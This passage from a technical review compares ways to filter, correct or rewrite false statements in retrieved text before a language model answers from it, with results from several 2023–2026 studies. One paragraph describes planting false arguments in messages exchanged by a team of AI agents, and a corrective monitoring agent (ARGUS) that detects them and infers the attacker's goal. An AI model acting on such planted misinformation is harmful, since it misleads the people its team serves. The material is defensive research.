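Mask-to-Correct is a recent method of this kind, which Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, designed for single claims. Take the false claim "The Giver is a TV show" (it is a film). The method first selects up to ten phrases that are relevant to the claim's meaning and different from one another. It makes a copy of the claim with each phrase blanked out, such as "The Giver is a ___". It doesn't check at this stage whether a phrase is wrong. A language model then fills each blank with the help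 of retrieved evidence, which produces a set of candidate corrections. Finally, the method scores the candidates, with the original claim among them, and picks the highest. For an original claim $c$, a candidate $c'$ and evidence $E$, the score is

$$F(c') = \lambda \cdot \text{DocNLI}(c', E) + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \text{ROUGE-L}(c, c')$$

The DocNLI model estimates how well the evidence supports the candidate. ROUGE-L measures how much of the original wording the candidate keeps, in the same order. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

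The second term discourages unnecessary changes, but it also favors keeping errors. In the *Giver* example, the evidence score was 0.997 for the correction, "film", and 0.975 for the original false claim, "TV show". For similarity to the original wording, the correction scored 0.767 and the original claim scored 1. With equal weights, the false claim scores higher overall, 0.988 to 0.882. The correction would score higher only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.91.

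An extended version runs the method with several retrievers and takes a majority vote, which can make an error harder to notice. One input gave the number of Mormons as 417, a truncation of the correct figure, 15,882,417. One candidate had the right number, but it was outvoted and the final answer was 64,123. A reader might have doubted that a worldwide church had 417 members, but 64,123 is less obviously wrong. In another case, the method changed "LinkedIn is based in Spain" to "LinkedIn is not based in Spain", which is true but doesn't help someone who wants to know where the company is based.

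Using evidence improved the edits on average. Santra and colleagues scored them with SARI, which compares the words an edit adds, keeps and deletes with those in a reference correction. On 3,882 general-knowledge claims, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 43.2 when correcting claims from memory, 46.9 with evidence in the prompt, and 50.7 with the full method and voting. SARI gives partial credit for similar wording, so these scores don't measure how many of the final claims were true. They also don't measure what happens to the sentences around a claim in a longer passage.

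ARGUS comes closer to a truth filter because it corrects text on its way from one model to another. Li, Mi and colleagues built it for teams of AI agents that work on a task by exchanging messages (*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). A corrective agent monitors the most important channels between the others. It checks each message sentence by sentence, compares suspicious statements with its own parametric knowledge, and writes a correction if they conflict. It is instructed to make the correction persuasive. It also guesses what an attacker wants the team to believe, which the system uses to choose the channels to monitor in the next round.

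Li and colleagues planted false arguments in 108 tasks and ran them with four models, the newest of which was DeepSeek-V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. On average, the teams completed about 87% of tasks with no attack, 71% under attack without ARGUS and 78% under attack with it. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how far the final output served the attacker's goal, prompt-based attacks scored 4.9 without ARGUS and 3.5 with it. Giving the corrective agent the true facts lowered the score only slightly further, to 3.3.

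That small difference is probably due to the choice of falsehoods. Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts information already stored in a model, so the corrective agent usually had the facts it needed. They acknowledge that time-sensitive information from outside sources would probably need a more sophisticated defence.

The Riemann passage contains exactly that kind of information. A filter with old knowledge that corrects sentence 5 instead of deleting it might produce:

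> As of November 2026, nobody has proved the hypothesis.

Deletion would have left the model without the news. This version gives it a page from November 2026 that appears to report the opposite. A model that rightly favors recent sources over its own memory is now more likely to give the wrong answer, and the system may cite the original page in support. Even an accurate correction causes a smaller citation problem, because a user who follows the citation for the $1 million prize will find $10 million on the page.

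### Writing the passage out again

In the fourth operation, the model reads the passage and writes a clean version of all of it. The idea goes back to *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023), which describes a way to keep irrelevant text from swaying a model's answer. In that method, the model regenerates its context $x$ as a new text $x'$ and then answers from $x'$ alone, so one model is both the filter and the reader in the filter-and-reader pipeline.

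Their main test used 200 trivia prompts in which the user added an opinion, such as a guess that Johnny Depp plays in the band Dogstar. Llama 2 70B answered 62.8% of them correctly. When it first rewrote the prompt to remove the opinion, it answered 80.3% correctly, close to its 82.0% on prompts with no added opinion. In a second test, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on maths problems that contained irrelevant sentences on the same topic.

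The model had to recognise opinions and irrelevant sentences in these tests, not falsehoods, so the results don't carry over to truth filtering. They do show one drawback of removing text. Some of the users' guesses were right, and leaving those in made the model more accurate than it was without any guess. The rewriting step removed right and wrong guesses alike, which eliminated that gain.

The model also made unrequested changes when rewriting. The question in the Dogstar prompt was which American actor also performs with the band, but the model changed it to who performs with the band. The original wording remained elsewhere in the rewrite, and the model correctly answered Keanu Reeves. On its own, though, the new question could also be answered correctly by naming any other member of the band.

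Weston and Sukhbaatar mention that some models had trouble copying everything they needed, and that whatever the rewrite wrongly omits is lost. They suggest giving the reader both $x$ and $x'$ instead. This protects against lost information, but the text that the filter was meant to remove can still influence the answer.

Similar losses occur when models rewrite technical text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two raters compared scientific abstracts with versions rewritten by language models. Both independently noted missing details, changed notation, and abbreviations without their definitions. An abbreviation without its definition resembles a pronoun whose referent has been deleted, except that the model introduces the problem while rewriting.

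An outdated filter might rewrite the Riemann passage like this:

> The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is an unsolved problem about the distribution of the prime numbers. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof.

The prize is now correct and the text reads better than the original. But the word "unsolved" doesn't come from any of the five sentences. The model could easily add it while merging the first two, both of which it had judged true. Code that compares the names and numbers in the two versions would detect that Alpöge and November 2026 are missing, but not that "unsolved" was added.

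### How much damage editing does

Two studies from 2026 measure how often models damage text while editing it. Neither tests a truth filter on retrieved passages, but both give an idea of the risk.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures damage to edited documents without needing a correct answer written for every task. It pairs each editing task with its reverse. For example, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one, in date order. If it makes no mistakes in either direction, the result matches the original. Code extracts and compares the contents of both versions, so changing a quantity in a recipe lowers the score but reordering the ingredients doesn't.

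The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, music notation and computer code. Laban and colleagues ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, with 19 models. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |
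| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 10.0 |

A filter normally edits a passage once, so the first column is more relevant. The second matters for systems that clean the same stored text repeatedly or pass it through a chain of agents.

Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the damage, while many others were almost perfect. In the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 13.9% of GPT-5.4's lost that much. If a filter damaged passages this badly at GPT-5.4's rate, a developer who checked five random passages would find no serious damage about half the time.

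Laban and colleagues also counted the elements of each document, such as the steps in a recipe, before and after a round trip. They classed any drop in the count as deletion and the remaining loss as corruption of content that was still there. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly corrupted it. A length check would therefore catch many of a weak model's failures but few of a strong model's. For a strong model, it makes more sense to compare every number, date and name with the original.

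When Laban and colleagues let models open files and run code, GPT-5.4's score after 20 edits fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and the three other models they tested also did worse. This is not evidence against deleting sentences by code, because the models could choose how to edit, and even GPT-5.4 relied on running code for only 45% of its edits. A filter that accepts only sentence numbers from the model removes that choice.

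Several differences suggest that a filter would do less damage than these scores imply. The tasks required models to reorganise whole documents, and local changes were easier. The documents were also longer than a typical retrieved passage, at about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and came with other files. In a separate test of document length, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 after two edits at 1,000 tokens and 90.1 at 10,000. Newer models will probably do better too, since the OpenAI scores that Laban and colleagues report after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for a version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for a version of GPT-5.4 released 16 months later. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce such errors with verification steps and specialised tools, but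 it gives no new measurements of the reduction.

The other study, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), compares deletion, replacement and rewriting directly. It repaired answers that models wrote from source documents, not the documents themselves. The repairs targeted claims that the source didn't support, whether or not those claims were true.

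Mulakkayala and colleagues started with 2,700 answers in which human annotators had marked unsupported text. A detector flagged 916 answers as faulty, and code split these into 7,926 claims. Qwen 2.5 32B classified 3,014 of the claims as unsupported. The researchers then repaired every flagged answer in three ways. The first deleted all 3,014 claims. The second tried to replace each claim with the closest matching text from the source, and deleted the claim if the replacement failed a check. The third had a smaller model rewrite the claim, and if that failed, tried replacement and then deletion. The check rejected new text if it contained a number, date or name absent from the source, or if Qwen classified it as unsupported.

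| | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Claims replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Answers still judged faulty (91.4% before repair) | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |

Deletion lost the most text because it removed supported claims along with unsupported ones. In one example, an answer stated that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the possible prison term. Deletion removed both claims, while replacement and rewriting kept the prison term. Overall, deletion kept 64.3% of the text and rewriting kept 80.1%.

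Keeping more text wasn't always better. In a restaurant review, the replacement method swapped a claim about the ambiance for a sentence calling the menu "scattered and overwhelming", and the study's measure counted this as retained content. The model also proposed 1,686 rewrites, and the check rejected 773 that a filter without such a check would have passed to the reader.

The last row of the table comes from Llama 3.1 70B, one of three models that judged the results. All three ranked the methods in the same order, though for Llama the gap between replacement and rewriting was small enough to be due to chance. The exact percentages are unreliable, since Llama agreed with the annotators on only 21.6% of the unrepaired answers they had found faultless. The measure also favours deletion, because a shorter answer has fewer claims to criticise.

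The repairs also changed sound answers. Annotators had marked 176 of the 916 flagged answers as clean, and all three methods edited 83.5% of these wrongly flagged answers. Deletion left the 176 answers with an average of 74.6% of their text. The detector had not flagged another 1,581 clean answers, so the pipeline edited about 8% of all clean answers. The 83.5% rate is still a reason for caution about relying on a second check to undo the mistakes of a first. Annotators had left unmarked 60% of the rejected claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the annotations.

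Mulakkayala and colleagues checked each claim against a source document and took replacements from it. A truth filter has a harder task in this respect because it edits the source documents themselves, so it needs other evidence to check claims and to replace them.

### Whether a reader can notice a deletion

If the reader noticed that text was missing, it could search again or express doubt, but models seem to be worse at noticing missing text than wrong text. *AutoIndexer* (2026) describes a model trained to find and repair errors in its own drafts. In tests with 100 examples of each kind of error, it recognised about 90% of the drafts with extra or swapped text. When text was missing, it attempted a repair in only 43% of cases, and it chose the right place in 60% of those attempts.

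Missing text is hardest to detect when the words on either side still fit together. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) gives an example from a diffusion language model, which revises many words in parallel. Deleting the "'s" from "Let's break" produced "Let break", which the model left unchanged because it detected no error in the nearby words.

Both cases involve short gaps and models trained to repair text, so they are only indirect evidence about a reader in a RAG system. But removing a whole sentence usually leaves no grammatical trace, which should make the gap harder to notice. In the shortened Riemann passage, the three remaining sentences read naturally in sequence, and nothing suggests that the page had reported a proof.

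The filter can leave a marker where it removes text, such as "[One sentence removed: it reported a recent event that the filter could not confirm.]" Code can insert the marker from a fixed list of reasons, so the model still writes nothing that the reader sees. If the question is whether the hypothesis is still open, that marker would give the reader a reason to search for news before answering. A bare "[removed]" would be less useful, because the missing sentence could equally have been about the prize money.

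## What filtering does to answer accuracy

Filtering corrupted text usually makes answers more accurate, but sometimes only slightly. In one test of a truth-filtering prompt, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The same model gained about 10 points when it received the unfiltered text with an instruction to override false claims. The test didn't measure how the filter affects accuracy when the text is correct.

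A filter can affect the answer in four ways:

- It removes an error that the reader would have repeated, so a wrong answer becomes right.
- It removes the evidence for the right answer, so the reader has to rely on memory.
- It adds an error, such as the word "unsolved" in the rewritten Riemann passage, and the reader repeats it.
- It leaves too little text to answer from, and the reader guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

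Many edits, such as deleting the false $10 million prize from the Riemann passage, leave the answer unchanged.

The change in accuracy is the share of answers that the filter fixes minus the share that it breaks:

$$\Delta = P(\text{wrong} \rightarrow \text{right}) - P(\text{right} \rightarrow \text{wrong})$$

A 3-point gain in accuracy could mean that a filter fixed 3 answers in 100 and broke none, or that it fixed 20 and broke 17. The results below include only the overall change. "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer also both count as incorrect, so accuracy can't show whether filtering makes the model guess more.

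### The most that ideal selection could gain

In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Oh and Thorne (2023) estimated how much removing every harmful passage could improve a reader model's accuracy. They used FiD, as Hong and colleagues did. FiD ignores the order of its passages, so a change in its answer comes from which passages it is given.

For questions that FiD answered correctly from one good passage, adding a passage that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer changed 8.3% of the answers, and adding four such passages changed 15.9%. Adding four random passages changed only 2.0%.

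For the main estimate, Oh and Thorne used the top 100 passages from a search for each question. They gave FiD the first passage, then the first two, and so on up to all 100, checking the answer each time. They counted a passage as harmful if adding it turned a right answer wrong. With all 100 passages, FiD answered 52.5% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset correctly, but it answered 62.3% correctly with at least one of these sets of passages. On TriviaQA, another standard dataset, the figures were 72.3% and 77.7%.

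These gaps of about 10 and 5 points are optimistic because a question counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right, so some successes may be luck. But when Oh and Thorne removed the harmful passages and ran FiD again, it reached 61.8% and 77.6%, which is nearly the full gain. With two other retrievers, the same procedure gained only 2 to 3 points on Natural Questions.

Some of the apparent harm also came from scoring errors. Oh and Thorne read 100 cases in which a passage seemed to have made the answer wrong. In 51 of them, the fault was in the dataset, which might, for example, list only one of several actors who had played a character. Rescoring the answers with language models, which accept different wordings, still left a gap of about 9 points.

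Finding the harmful passages this way requires the correct answers, which a filter in actual use doesn't have. Oh and Thorne therefore trained three classifiers to tell harmful passages from helpful ones. None did better than labelling every passage helpful, which would have been right 77% of the time. Oh and Thorne suspect the two kinds were equally relevant to the question, so the classifiers had little to distinguish them by.

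A harmful passage in this experiment may be true, because a true passage about a related subject can mislead a language model, as the out-of-scope texts in MisleadQA did. A filter that removed all false statements and nothing else would therefore achieve only part of the gain, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

### A filtering prompt on corrupted passages

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tested a prompt that filters for truth. It is by Chen, Qian and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied correction suppression. They took 2,250 items in equal parts from the standard datasets Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a corrupted copy of each item's context, with a swapped entity, a shifted date, a logical contradiction or distracting evidence. The researchers checked 200 copies by hand and found a genuine conflict in 92% of them.

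The filter was a prompt that told Gemini 2.5 Flash to paraphrase the context and omit any claim that seemed fake or severely violated established knowledge. The model then answered from this paraphrase. The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of three alternatives: answering from the corrupted text, answering from the corrupted text with an instruction to override anything in it that conflicted with well-established facts, and answering with no context.

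| Type of corruption | Unfiltered | Filtered | Unfiltered, told to override | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | 58.4% | 68.0% | 79.3% | 43.7% |
| Logical contradiction | 56.0% | 64.5% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Shifted date | 68.8% | 65.5% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Distracting evidence | 68.8% | 67.0% | 69.2% | 44.4% |
| Average | 63.0% | 66.3% | 73.5% | 44.7% |

Filtering helped with swapped entities and contradictions but not with shifted dates or distracting evidence. Each figure for a single type has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so the apparent losses in the third and fourth rows could be due to chance, but the 9.6-point gain on swapped entities is too large for that. The averages have margins of about 2 points each, and their ranges overlap slightly. If the two sets of answers were independent, the average gain of 3.3 points would have a margin of about 2.8, so it is probably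 real but could be well under 1 point.

Filtering probably did poorly on dates because a wrong year seldom looks fake. A filter that removes only severe violations of common knowledge will catch a famous company with the wrong founder more easily than a treaty dated two years late. But filtering may not be the cause of the lower score, since two other prompts that left the text alone also scored below the plain prompt on shifted dates. One asked the model to reason step by step (63.2%), and the other asked it to note whether the context was relevant, supported the answer and contradicted what it knew (66.0%).

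The design makes it hard to attribute the overall gain to removing false text. The prompt combines deletion with paraphrase, which can lose or change details that the filter never judged false. Without the filter, the model had to answer based on the context. With the filter, it was also told to use its own world knowledge, which may account for some of the 3.3-point gain.

The instruction to override false context is a fairer comparison because it also let the model use its own knowledge. It scored 7.2 points higher than the filter. The prompt that asked for notes on the context scored 67.0%, about the same as the filter. On these records, the filter had no advantage over simpler prompts that left the original text in place.

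Gemini answered 63.0% of the items correctly from corrupted contexts and only 44.7% with no context. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the corruptions changed one premise and left other evidence intact. A filter that dropped every passage containing an error would have removed that evidence too and pushed accuracy towards 44.7%.

Filtering might improve accuracy much more when the whole context supports a falsehood. In a separate worst-case test, the researchers gave the model 500 questions from TruthfulQA, each with one context that stated the most common misconception. Accuracy was 15.0%, but they didn't test whether a filter would raise it.

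Chen and colleagues give no score for the filter on clean contexts in the main text or the appendix, which is the biggest gap in the results. Without a filter, Gemini scored 84.9% on the clean records. Corruption lowered that score by 21.9 points, and the filter recovered 15% of the loss. If most retrieved passages are correct, even a small loss on clean text could cancel out the filter's gain. Such a loss is plausible, since a more elaborate conflict-handling prompt from the same study lowered accuracy on clean records by about 18 points.

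The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the false statements, filtered the text and answered the questions. A model may find its own false statements unusually easy or hard to spot, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out this bias. They didn't run the filter on any other model.

### Dropping whole segments

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, tested a filter that removes segments of the context and leaves the rest unchanged. A model labels each segment as appropriate or inappropriate, code drops the inappropriate ones, and the model answers from what remains. All four models they used had fewer than 3 billion parameters.

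"Inappropriate" covers more than falsehood here. The test collection has 7,607 questions, each with useful text and one of four kinds of bad text: fake news, simple factual falsehoods, hate speech or private information. Only the first two are relevant to a filter for false statements. The fake news consists of political statements from a fact-checking site and advertisements collected from service providers, with invented company names. A typical factual falsehood is that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English.

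In the first experiment, each question came with three good segments and two bad ones. GPT-4o rated how closely each answer matched a reference answer, from 0 to 100. This rating is the study's closest proxy for accuracy.

| Model | Fake news: no context | All segments | Filtered | Falsehoods: no context | All segments | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 48.5 | 66.3 | 75.6 | 51.7 | 38.9 | 76.9 |
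| Qwen2 1.5B | 46.1 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 49.8 | 29.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.5 | 67.4 | 69.1 | 61.8 | 37.9 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.6 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 43.7 | 41.9 | 79.4 |

Filtering raised scores by 26 to 38 points against simple falsehoods, but against fake news only Phi-2 gained more than 4 points. With simple falsehoods, two false segments out of five had made every model score lower than it did with no context, and filtering raised every model above that level. A small model can probably recognise that a French actress spoke French, but it has much less information for judging a politician's statement about a state budget.

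The second experiment varied the number of bad segments from 0 to 19 in a context that was always 20 segments long. Wang and colleagues scored "response quality", which averaged how well the answer matched the reference answer with a "cleanliness" rating for how well it avoided the bad content.

| Bad segments out of 20 | Qwen2, unfiltered | Qwen2, filtered | Phi-2, unfiltered | Phi-2, filtered | Llama 3.2, unfiltered | Llama 3.2, filtered |
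|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 74.1 | 74.9 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| 1 (5%) | 61.9 | 72.7 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 72.6 |
| 5 (25%) | 59.3 | 58.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 | 67.0 | 72.9 |
| 19 (95%) | 47.8 | 55.5 | 52.5 | 75.4 | 66.0 | 72.2 |

For Qwen2, the filter almost repaired the damage from one bad segment, gained nothing with five, and recovered about 8 points with 19. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the filter misses some bad segments, and that a few leftovers do disproportionate harm. They adapt a model of animal learning, the Rescorla–Wagner model, to describe this. Let $V_i$ be the probability that a model bases its output on text of type $i$. One more segment of that type changes it by roughly

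$$\Delta V_i \approx \frac{\alpha_i \beta}{1 - \gamma}(1 - V_i)$$

The fraction in front stays about constant as long as the total amount of context does, so the change is largest when $V_i$ is small. The first bad segment therefore has more influence than the tenth. The unfiltered Qwen2 scores fit this pattern, with the first bad segment lowering quality by 12.2 points and the next 18 together lowering it by 14.1. Larger models can be vulnerable too. One piece of fake news among twenty accurate ones lowered GPT-4o's response quality by 23%.

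If this is right, a filter that catches 80% of bad segments removes much less than 80% of the harm. But the role of the missed segments is Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, and the scores can't confirm it because they combine the effect of missing bad segments with the effect of wrongly removing good ones. Wrong removals should matter more as the share of bad segments rises, because when 19 of 20 segments are bad, the only good one may hold the answer.

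The decline didn't occur with every model. The filtered scores of Phi-2 and Llama 3.2 stayed between 68 and 76 at every level of bad content. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to unstable filtering accuracy. A filter that works with one bad page in the results may fail with five, so a developer has to test both cases with the model that will do the filtering.

The first row of the table suggests that filtering clean text doesn't reduce accuracy, but the test is easy in this respect. Each question originally came with only about five pieces of text, and the researchers could enlarge a context by adding reworded copies or new source names. With so much repetition, a filter can wrongly drop several of 20 good segments without losing any information. The Riemann passage mentions the proof only once, so dropping that mention would remove the information entirely.

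The cleanliness rating also rewards a filter for deleting too much. An answer written without context can't repeat anything bad from it, so it scores well on cleanliness even if it is wrong. In the fake-news test with five segments, Qwen2's average of the two ratings was higher with no context (64.7) than with filtered context (59.7), even though its answers matched the reference much less closely (46.1 with no context, 66.3 with filtered context). The same problem may explain why Phi-2, after filtering, scored higher with one good segment and 19 bad ones than with 20 good ones.

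### Filtering a wrong draft or revising it

The largest gains from filtering come from an experiment that used no retrieved documents. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem and a wrong draft solution that a model had written earlier. The draft made similar errors more likely in new solutions, an effect they call contextual drag. They then compared two ways of cleaning the draft before the model used it.

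REVISE takes two steps. The model corrects the draft, and then it solves the problem with the corrected draft in its context. FILTER takes three:

1. The model reads only the problem and writes a general plan for solving it, without working anything out.
2. It reads the draft and copies out only the steps that are correct, useful and in line with the plan.
3. It solves the problem with those steps in its context.

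The results below are for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Cheng and colleagues used 132 of its 198 questions, choosing those that strong open-weight models got right only some of the time. Each model answered every question 16 times.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check it | Wrong draft, not told to check it | After REVISE | After FILTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.24% | 35.70% | 38.16% | 46.88% | 54.88% |
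| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.97% | 16.86% | 26.66% | 33.33% | 43.70% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.81% | 49.43% | 39.44% | 48.15% | 68.47% |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.61% | 35.27% | 27.46% | 35.27% | 55.73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.62% | 34.19% | 22.68% | 27.04% | 58.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.77% | 27.13% | 18.75% | 25.24% | 45.27% |

Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 57.62% to 22.68% when it saw a wrong draft. FILTER raised it to 58.38%, and REVISE raised it slightly, to 27.04%. Accuracy was 34.19% when the prompt told the model to check the draft first, but the final steps of FILTER and REVISE contained no such instruction, so 22.68% is the matching baseline. Across the six models, FILTER gained an average of about 26 points over the baseline without the instruction, and REVISE about 7.

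Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to when the model first sees the draft. In REVISE, it reads the whole wrong solution before correcting it, so the drag affects the correction too. In FILTER, it plans first, which gives it something independent to compare the draft with. A truth filter might likewise notice more errors if the model wrote down what it expected before reading a passage, but it might also reject more news, because its expectations would come from old training data.

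Only FILTER had a plan, which may account for much of its advantage, so the comparison doesn't show that deletion beats rewriting in general. In competition mathematics, REVISE often did better. On 21 problems from a 2025 contest, GPT-OSS-120B scored 68.75% after REVISE and 59.23% after FILTER, and three of the other five models also did better with REVISE. A model can find the right value by redoing a calculation, but it is harder for it to supply a fact it never learned.

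FILTER was also erratic. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, Qwen3-32B scored 70.62% with no draft, 39.08% after FILTER cleaned one wrong draft, and 66.93% after it cleaned two. On GPQA, FILTER worked with one wrong draft but failed with two, where the model scored 31.72%. The other models' scores did not fall as sharply on either test.

On GPQA, FILTER brought every model to within about 4 points of the accuracy it had with no draft. That was close to the best that could be expected, because a wrong draft contains little that the model couldn't produce itself. Discarding the draft would have worked about as well and taken less computation. This experiment mostly tests whether a filter removes false statements. A filter for a RAG system also has to keep useful information, because the system can't simply discard documents that hold information the model lacks.

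Cheng and colleagues estimate that FILTER adds at least twice the original computation, and that the amount rises with the number of drafts and cleaning steps. With one draft, FILTER needs three model calls instead of one. A RAG system that applied it to five passages separately would need seven: one for the plan, five for filtering and one for the answer. Cleaning several texts in one call takes less computation but is often less thorough.

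### Stronger models and newer facts

None of these three studies ran a filter on a leading proprietary model, but all three tested stronger models on unfiltered corrupted text. On Chen and colleagues' corrupted records, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 79.0% of questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 76.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 79.4%, compared with 63.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the difference may be because Gemini wrote the corruptions, which might mislead it more than other models.

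Cheng and colleagues found a similar difference in mathematics. On the 21 contest problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 58.63% to 20.54% and GPT-5's from 91.07% to 84.82%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.40%. If a reader already resists most of the errors, a filter can prevent few wrong answers, but deleting true sentences can still turn right answers into wrong ones. A stronger filter should delete fewer true sentences, so it is hard to predict from these results whether it would raise or lower a strong reader's accuracy.

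The test material probably favours filters as well. Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER date from 2018 and 2019, and the simple falsehoods in Wang and colleagues' collection come from a 2022 dataset. Most of the facts were available when the models were trained, so a filter could often detect errors using what it had learned in training, and there was little true news for it to delete by mistake. These experiments therefore don't test for the mistake that the outdated filter made with the Riemann passage. Filtering raised accuracy here, but it could lower accuracy on questions about recent events.

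### Guessing when the evidence is gone

When a filter removes the only evidence, the reader still has text about the right subject, but the text no longer answers the question. The reader should then search again or reply that it doesn't know. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied how often models do this. They call the context $C$ sufficient for the question $Q$ if it supports some plausible answer $A'$:

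$$(Q, C) \text{ is sufficient} \iff \text{there is an } A' \text{ that plausibly answers } Q \text{ given } C$$

A context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

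The definition of sufficiency doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a passage with a false answer can be sufficient. This makes sufficiency easy to check in a working system, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, classified 93% of 115 hand-labelled cases correctly.

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is welcome, since the documents often contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident.

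They didn't test filters, but a filter can easily create this situation, as the shortened Riemann passage shows. A language model with no documents might mention its knowledge cutoff, but if it is given three true sentences about a Millennium Prize Problem, it may be more likely to answer that the problem is open.

Making the system abstain whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. The models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, and sometimes the text supplied a missing fact that they could combine with what they knew. Other correct answers were lucky guesses, especially on yes/no questions. Models trained to answer "I don't know" still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

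Joren and colleagues had more success with a separate step that decides whether to show the answer. It combines the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, and withholds the answer if the score falls below a threshold. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The developer can set a high threshold for medical questions and a lower one where a wrong answer does little harm.

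A system with a truth filter could run the sufficiency check both before and after filtering. The original Riemann passage is sufficient to answer whether the hypothesis is still open, but the shortened one isn't. From that change, the system could tell that the filter had removed an answer, but not whether the answer was true. It could then search for other reports of the proof. Comparing the two checks only detects deletions. If the filter rewrites the passage to call the hypothesis "unsolved", the new text is also sufficient, and the language model will have a clear but wrong answer to repeat.

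## Leaving the text in and handling the conflict

Once a filter deletes a true sentence, the language model can't recover it from the filtered text. A developer can avoid this by leaving the retrieved text unchanged and altering how the language model uses it, either through the prompt or by modifying the model. This still requires judging which statements are false, so a model with outdated knowledge can still reject accurate news. But the rejected sentence stays in the input, where the language model can quote it or search for more about it.

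### Telling the reader to override false context

The simplest alternative is a single instruction telling the model to answer from both the context and its own knowledge. Chen and colleagues wrote this override instruction, and it outscored the filtering prompt they tested on corrupted passages. Under the instruction, the model should treat the context as the main evidence if it agrees with well-established facts, but prefer whichever source is more reliable if the context seems to conflict with well-established science or history. The instruction also forbids written reasoning, which keeps the answer short.

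The case for this method is strong. It beat the filter by 7.2 points on the corrupted records, and it needs no separate cleaning step. The model still sees the rest of a passage when one detail is false, and because the text isn't paraphrased, nothing in it can be lost or changed that way.

The instruction's weakness is the phrase "well-established", which for a model means established when its training data ended. For a model with outdated training data, the report of the Riemann proof conflicts with established mathematics, so the instruction gives it a reason to answer that the problem is still open. Chen and colleagues also report no score for the instruction on clean text, so their study doesn't show how often it makes a model reject a correct passage.

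### Context-driven decomposition

Chen and colleagues' main method, context-driven decomposition, makes the model work through the conflict in writing. One prompt sets out five steps:

1. Extract the answer that the context implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare the two answers and decide whether they conflict.
4. If they do, find the statements responsible and judge whether they violate established history or science.
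5. Resolve the conflict and give the most reliable answer.

Suppose a passage names Albert Einstein as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Step 1 gives Einstein, step 2 gives Wilhelm Röntgen, step 4 traces the conflict to one sentence, and step 5 gives Röntgen.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column is the worst-case TruthfulQA test, where the only context was a common misconception.

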